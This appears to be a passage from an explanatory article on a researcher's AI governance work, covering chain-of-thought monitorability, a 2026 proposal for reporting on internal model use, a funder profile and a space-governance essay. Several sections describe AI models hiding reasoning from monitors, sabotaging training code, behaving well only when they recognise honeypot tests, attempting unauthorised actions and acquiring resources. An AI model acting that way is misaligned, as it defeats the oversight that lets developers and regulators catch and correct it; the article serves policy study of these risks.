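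The post was less optimistic than the report's summary. Its author had informally asked some technical AI safety researchers how much more efficient neuralese would be by the time of AGI. Their median answer was tenfold, though they disagreed hugely, and the author guessed that coordination would probably fail if the advantage was more than about threefold. The poll is weak evidence of the true figure, because it was small and concerned a technology that did not yet work better than the alternative. But if the median answer is roughly right, voluntary promises have little chance of lasting.

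Coordination could also backfire. If companies kept to readable designs for a few years and then abandoned them all at once, they might apply huge amounts of computing power to the new designs and cause a sudden, dangerous jump in ability. The author still leaned towards preserving readable reasoning, because a few more years of insight into AI systems could help safety research, but considered it "less of a clear win" than they had at the start of the project.

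Another reason for doubt emerged while the three were finishing the report, when OpenAI and Apollo Research published examples of reasoning by OpenAI's o3 model that people could hardly understand, including the phrase "glean disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The model still wrote its reasoning in words, so a ban on neuralese would not have helped. The post suggested that developers might avoid such unreadable reasoning by paraphrasing a model's reasoning during training, so that the model could not come to rely on a private vocabulary.

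### How readable models were by late 2026

OpenAI ran the first large set of tests in *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* and found most leading reasoning models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". Longer reasoning was easier to monitor, and reading a model's reasoning worked far better than watching only its actions and final answers. That supports the report's claim that something valuable would be lost if the chain of thought disappeared.

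Companies also came to accept part of its advice, at least in principle. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published an issue brief recommending that developers create standard tests of monitorability and publish the results where appropriate. It also advised them, all else equal, not to train models to make their reasoning "look nice", since a model might then learn to hide its real reasons. Companies' own disclosures were still incomplete. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposed four measures for developers to publish, covering how natural and faithful the reasoning is and how much it helps a monitor catch bad behaviour, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each left out at least one.

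OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Axios reported that the model wrote out its reasoning less often than earlier ones. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected monitoring to keep getting harder. OpenAI said that the change was unintentional and that Astra did not reason in a hidden layer. It disputed a report by the news site The Information that a new technique for improving performance might have made the model's thinking less transparent. OpenAI had used chain-of-thought monitoring to look for risky behaviour while training and evaluating Astra, but it was unclear how much such monitors would miss, as a LessWrong post on evaluating monitorability pointed out.

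So leading models still reasoned in words, but monitors had less to read. Outsiders also could not easily tell how close companies were to the designs that Delaney and his co-authors feared. That same month, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* asked companies to publish externally verified information on how much reasoning their models could do without writing it down. It proposed using a Google DeepMind measure called opaque serial depth, roughly the longest sequence of computing steps a model can complete before it has to produce something people can read.

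## The reporting standard of 2026 and the move to grantmaking

In April 2026 Delaney returned to the unreleased models he had warned about the year before, with a guide to what companies should tell regulators about them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, which IAPS published on 27 April, proposed a single kind of report that would suit the laws of California and New York as well as the European Union's code of practice. Delaney wrote it with Maheshwari and three contributors to the mapping study, Joe O'Brien, Theo Bearman and Oliver Guest.

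Their main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic's staff had an early version from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Even then, only a small group of cybersecurity partners got access, and Anthropic did not plan a general release. In 2025 Delaney and Acharya had predicted that companies would keep more of their best models to themselves. Mythos Preview only partly fits that forecast, because Anthropic said it restricted access to prevent cyberattacks, not to stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI had also used GPT-4 internally for longer, about six months, before releasing it.

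### What the laws ask for

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act have nearly identical wording. As Delaney and colleagues read them, both require frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models, to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Companies must also report on these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They must follow their plans, but neither law sets a minimum standard for what a plan contains.

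The EU's position is less clear. Its AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of developing and using the most powerful general-purpose models, but doesn't specify whether a company's own use counts. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which explains how to comply with the Act, includes a company's own use in its definition. Companies that sign the code must consider whether a model could automate AI research. They must also guard against theft and sabotage by insiders and by the models themselves, and tell the European AI Office how they use one model to build, supervise or test others. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

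All of these rules let companies decide much of what a report contains. The rules also have to deal with systems that keep changing. Delaney and colleagues cite *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (January 2026) by Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper on this problem. A public release is a single event that a regulator can ask about, but inside a company, engineers continually alter a model and give it new tools. Many small changes can add up to a system much riskier than the one the company assessed.

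### Two threats and three factors

Delaney and colleagues want each report to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. A company would only have to show that its internal use adds no meaningful risk to what public AI systems and other tools already create. This test is practical, but it gets easier to pass as public models become more dangerous.

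The safety case would address two threats separately. The first is that a model takes harmful actions on its own initiative. The second, the insider threat, is that an employee or contractor misuses, steals or tampers with a model. Either could lead to sabotaged AI research, a catastrophe such as a biological or cyber attack, or a copy of the model outside the company's control.

For each threat, the company would examine means, motive and opportunity, a scheme the guide takes from METR. Harm requires all three, so strong evidence that any one is missing lowers the estimated risk.

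| Threat | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI misbehaviour | Skill at programming, AI research, hacking and persuasion; ability to act or reason covertly | Behaviour when a model seems to be unwatched; cheating on tasks; signs of deception in its internal workings | Access to code and computers; human review; how often monitors catch bad behaviour |
| Insider threats | How much more the model helps with weapons than public models do; whether it refuses harmful requests from staff | Background checks; broken security rules; number of people flagged as a concern | Who can use or copy the model; logging; actions that need several people's approval |

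Some of this evidence would show outsiders how far a company has automated its own research. Delaney and colleagues suggest reporting two measures that public benchmarks cannot provide: the share of programming tasks a model can complete in the company's real code, and the cost of running AI researchers compared with the salaries of human ones.

They also ask how much of a model's reasoning people can read and whether training has made it harder to monitor. Delaney's 2025 report with Guest and Araujo dealt with the first question. Anthropic had accidentally trained against its models' chains of thought at least twice, affecting Mythos Preview and two other models, and was unsure how much this had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning.

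The evidence on insider threats would go to regulators in a confidential annex, since a malicious employee could exploit a detailed account of the company's defences. The guide covers outside attackers only when they work with an insider, whereas the 2025 op-ed with Covino focused on foreign governments. The reason given is that an internal model's weights are probably no easier to steal than a public model's. But the guide acknowledges elsewhere that an internal model may be much more worth stealing.

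### One new model, three questions

Suppose a company starts using a new model on 1 March to write code and run experiments. The company should first ask whether the model is riskier than any it has released. It could be riskier because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained with a new method that makes misalignment harder to rule out. This model is much better at programming than the company's public one, so it is in scope.

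The company then checks whether its previous safety case still holds. That safety case relied on its models being unable to sabotage training code without anyone noticing. The new model may be able to, so the company owes the regulator a full update within 14 days, by 15 March. If only part of the safety case had failed, the company would owe a shorter update on that part by the same date. A company with no safety case would have to write one.

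In April the engineers fix a bug in one of the model's tools and edit its standing instructions. Neither change needs its own report. The company sends a quarterly report on 15 June because three months have passed since the last one. If it has not started using anything riskier, it can largely repeat the March safety case and update figures such as the number of people with access. A serious, unforeseen incident in May would have required a new safety case without waiting for June.

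SB 53 instead covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Delaney and colleagues therefore advise companies to write at least a brief report on any model above that threshold, even if it is no riskier than their public models.

To catch warning signs early, Delaney and colleagues also ask companies to report odd behaviour during internal use even when it does no great harm, such as a model attempting unauthorised actions or unexpectedly acquiring resources. If another developer's model shows serious misalignment, they say a company should explain why it does not expect the same in its own.

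### Why motive matters most

A safety case that depends on a model's lack of ability will fail as models improve. Access controls and monitoring may work for longer, especially if the company regularly tests them by attacking them. But a model better than people at programming and hacking could find weaknesses its developers missed. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments about motive to become the most important in the long run, because once a model has the ability and the chance to do serious harm, safety depends on whether it is inclined to.

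Motive is also hard to measure. One method is a "honeypot" test, which gives a model what looks like an unmonitored chance to act against its developer. A model that recognises the test can behave well until it is over. The argument that ultimately matters most may therefore have some of the weakest evidence. Delaney and colleagues respond by requiring evidence on all three factors, so that one mistake does not undo the whole case, and by having companies present the strongest objections to their own conclusions.

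Human motives are no easier to assess. Background checks can miss foreign agents, and Anthropic had acknowledged that its security at the time could not defend against sophisticated insiders.

Delaney and colleagues concede that reporting cannot replace technical safeguards, and that a regulator gains little from a detailed report it cannot assess. They also expect the standard to need revision as AI becomes more capable.

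### From IAPS to Macroscopic

The guide lists Delaney as a research associate with the note "Work done while at IAPS", so he had left IAPS by the time it came out. The IAPS staff page, which lists him as a research assistant, is out of date. He now works on grantmaking and research at Macroscopic, which he describes as "an AI safety and S-risks funder".

Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit based in Basel, founded in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research. It became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, when it had about $200 million in assets, according to *Polaris Ventures*, an older version of the EA Forum's entry on the funder. In 2021 it committed $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation and $3 million to a research laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. Cooperative AI is research on helping AI systems work together and avoid conflict.

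Its own job advertisement, Macroscopic's *Operations Manager, Finance and Compliance*, describes a team of 14 with up to $100 million to deploy in a year. The money goes to three areas:

- artificial intelligence, including governance, cooperative AI and the welfare of AI systems;
- long-term risks to society from fanatical ideologies and malevolent people;
- animal welfare.

The EA Forum's current entry, *Macroscopic Ventures*, puts the funder's 2025 grants at around $30 million. The $100 million is an upper limit and includes investments, so its giving has not necessarily more than tripled. Past grantees include the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies s-risks, and the Institute for Law and AI. In 2024, Delaney wrote about weighing s-risks against extinction, so the funder's interests overlap with his.

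Under its original name, Macroscopic also invested in Anthropic's first two large funding rounds, which raised $124 million and $580 million from all investors, according to the EA Forum page on Anthropic. As long as it keeps its shares, Macroscopic has a financial interest in the rules it helps to shape by funding AI governance.

### Views on grantmaking and global health

In a forum discussion, Delaney agreed that it was odd for funders to say they were short of grantmakers when so many people wanted the job, but he thought they were right to set a high bar. He argued that people can learn the practical side of investigating and making grants fairly quickly, while good judgement about AI safety and strategy takes longer to develop. He therefore preferred turning AI safety researchers into grantmakers to teaching AI safety to grantmakers from other fields. He admitted that he was biased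 because he had moved from research to grantmaking himself.

He brought a similar concern with judgement to evaluating the programmes that funders support. Former participants may exaggerate how much a training programme changed their careers, so he suggested comparing them with applicants on the waiting list or those who had to miss the course for unrelated reasons. A small minority of participants probably accounts for most of the benefit, so the number who later work in AI safety is a poor measure of success. He also proposed that programmes rank their applicants and later check whether the ranking predicted their careers, which he had not yet been able to do for ERA's fellows in 2023.

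Delaney hoped that organisations with more funders would be more willing to criticise any one of those funders. He considered people in effective altruism unusually trustworthy, but still wanted the movement to have sound internal governance as it gained money and influence, with someone responsible for finding and correcting mistakes.

Delaney also returned to how transformative AI should change giving to global health, the question behind one of his 2022 posts on GiveWell. He suggested redoing many of GiveWell's analyses to account for such AI. He expected saving lives now to look much better and deworming to look much worse. By the time deworming raised people's earnings, everyone might be dead or rich, or medicine might have advanced enormously.

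The argument against deworming is stronger than the one for saving lives. Extinction and sudden wealth would both make a modest rise in later earnings matter less, but they affect the value of saving a life in opposite ways. A child saved today might live only a few more years or have a very long and prosperous life. The comparison therefore depends on how likely each outcome is, and Delaney gave no figures. He was also unsure how many donors expected TAI soon but still gave to present-day causes, and what TAI would mean for animal welfare.

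### A nightwatchman on every probe

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to navigate explosive AI progress, published Delaney's next piece, *A nightwatchman on every probe*, on 26 August 2026. The article proposes a way to govern civilisations spread across other stars. Delaney has said he co-wrote it, and Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter credits it to Mia Taylor, a research fellow there. Taylor was previously a researcher and interim research director at the Center on Long-Term Risk, according to Forethought's *Mia Taylor* page.

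The authors start from the fact that no government can police a galaxy from far away. News of an attack might take millions of years to arrive, and nearby civilisations might prefer to strengthen their own defences than to punish the attacker. If defending a star system is easier than conquering it, each system could govern itself in peace. But three dangers would remain:

- Settlers might race to claim resources and waste much of what they were racing for, for example by burning a star's energy to make their probes slightly faster.
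- A reckless civilisation might destroy everyone within reach. One speculative method is to trigger vacuum decay, which would destroy all particles in a bubble expanding at the speed of light.
- A cruel or misguided civilisation might create suffering on an astronomical scale, with nobody able to stop it.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* argues that across billions of galaxies, each with millions of star systems, even a very unlikely failure will happen somewhere. A billion galaxies with a million systems each makes 10¹⁵ systems. If each had a one-in-a-trillion chance of failure, about 1,000 would fail on average. This reasoning works for suffering and wasteful races, which can arise separately in each place. It does not show that vacuum decay will happen, because the laws of physics may rule it out everywhere, as the newsletter version notes.

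Distance would also make trade difficult. In the article's example, Earl on Earth devotes resources to something that Andy in the Andromeda galaxy values, and Andy promises to run digital copies of Earl in return. If Andy cheated, Earl might not find out for two million years, and would keep up his side of the bargain all that time.

The proposed solution is to put a superintelligent "nightwatchman" on every probe that leaves the solar system. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a government that only protects people, their property and their contracts. On arrival, the nightwatchman would stay powerful enough that nobody in the new colony could overpower it. It would block further probes unless they carried a copy of it, and would check how the colony used its computers and other resources. It could also enforce contracts between distant traders such as Earl and Andy,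 and perhaps collect taxes for shared projects. Otherwise the colony would govern itself.

The article's authors found the idea in passing in a supplement to AI 2040, by the AI Futures Project, and also credit earlier versions. They add that the nightwatchmen would have to go out with the first dangerous probes, because a rogue colony might outrun or defeat one that came later. They also want the expected number of failures over the whole future to be far below one, so with 10¹⁵ systems, each nightwatchman's chance of ever failing would have to be far below one in 10¹⁵.

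The paper discusses three drawbacks. The first is lock-in, since rules that are too broad or too hard to change could block moral progress forever, while rules that are too narrow or too easy to change would let dangerous people get around them. Second, the system could fail everywhere at once if every nightwatchman had the same fault. Using many different designs would reduce that danger but make it more likely that at least one was flawed. Third, some people would value a future under such surveillance less because it conflicts with their ideas of freedom, privacy or self-determination.

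To limit the surveillance, the authors suggest that the nightwatchmen switch themselves off once galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another. They acknowledge that a civilisation could still create terrible suffering within its own galaxy. Most lives might be lived after the nightwatchmen switch off, so most people might have no protection from that danger.

They would probably oppose the plan without a guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow set of rules. They would not trust any present government with such power, but think it will probably become possible to build AI systems with provably limited roles. The proposal depends on that prediction, because a nightwatchman would by design be too powerful for the colony to stop if it exceeded its role.

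A reader of the forum copy of *A nightwatchman on every probe* wanted to experiment before anyone left the solar system, by letting people's resources grow tenfold at a time and pausing after each step to see what went wrong. That would expose some problems early, but it could not reproduce the delays of governing across millions of light years.

Another forum user objected to Forethought's work more generally, calling it a departure from effective altruism's evidence-based roots and "indicative of an extreme echo chamber". Delaney agreed that few people were thinking about what an explosion in AI ability might involve, but said the number was growing. He also accepted that global health is much easier to study, because researchers can run randomised trials, but did not think this was a reason to ignore speculative questions about the future. He argued that if Forethought did not publish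 such work, it would stay in private documents where only people in the "echo chamber" could comment on it. He invited critiques of the article, but doubted that he and the critic could settle such a fundamental disagreement.

His own worry about the article was that people could leave most of these questions until they had solved AI alignment. He still found them useful to think about, as long as the answers stayed tentative.
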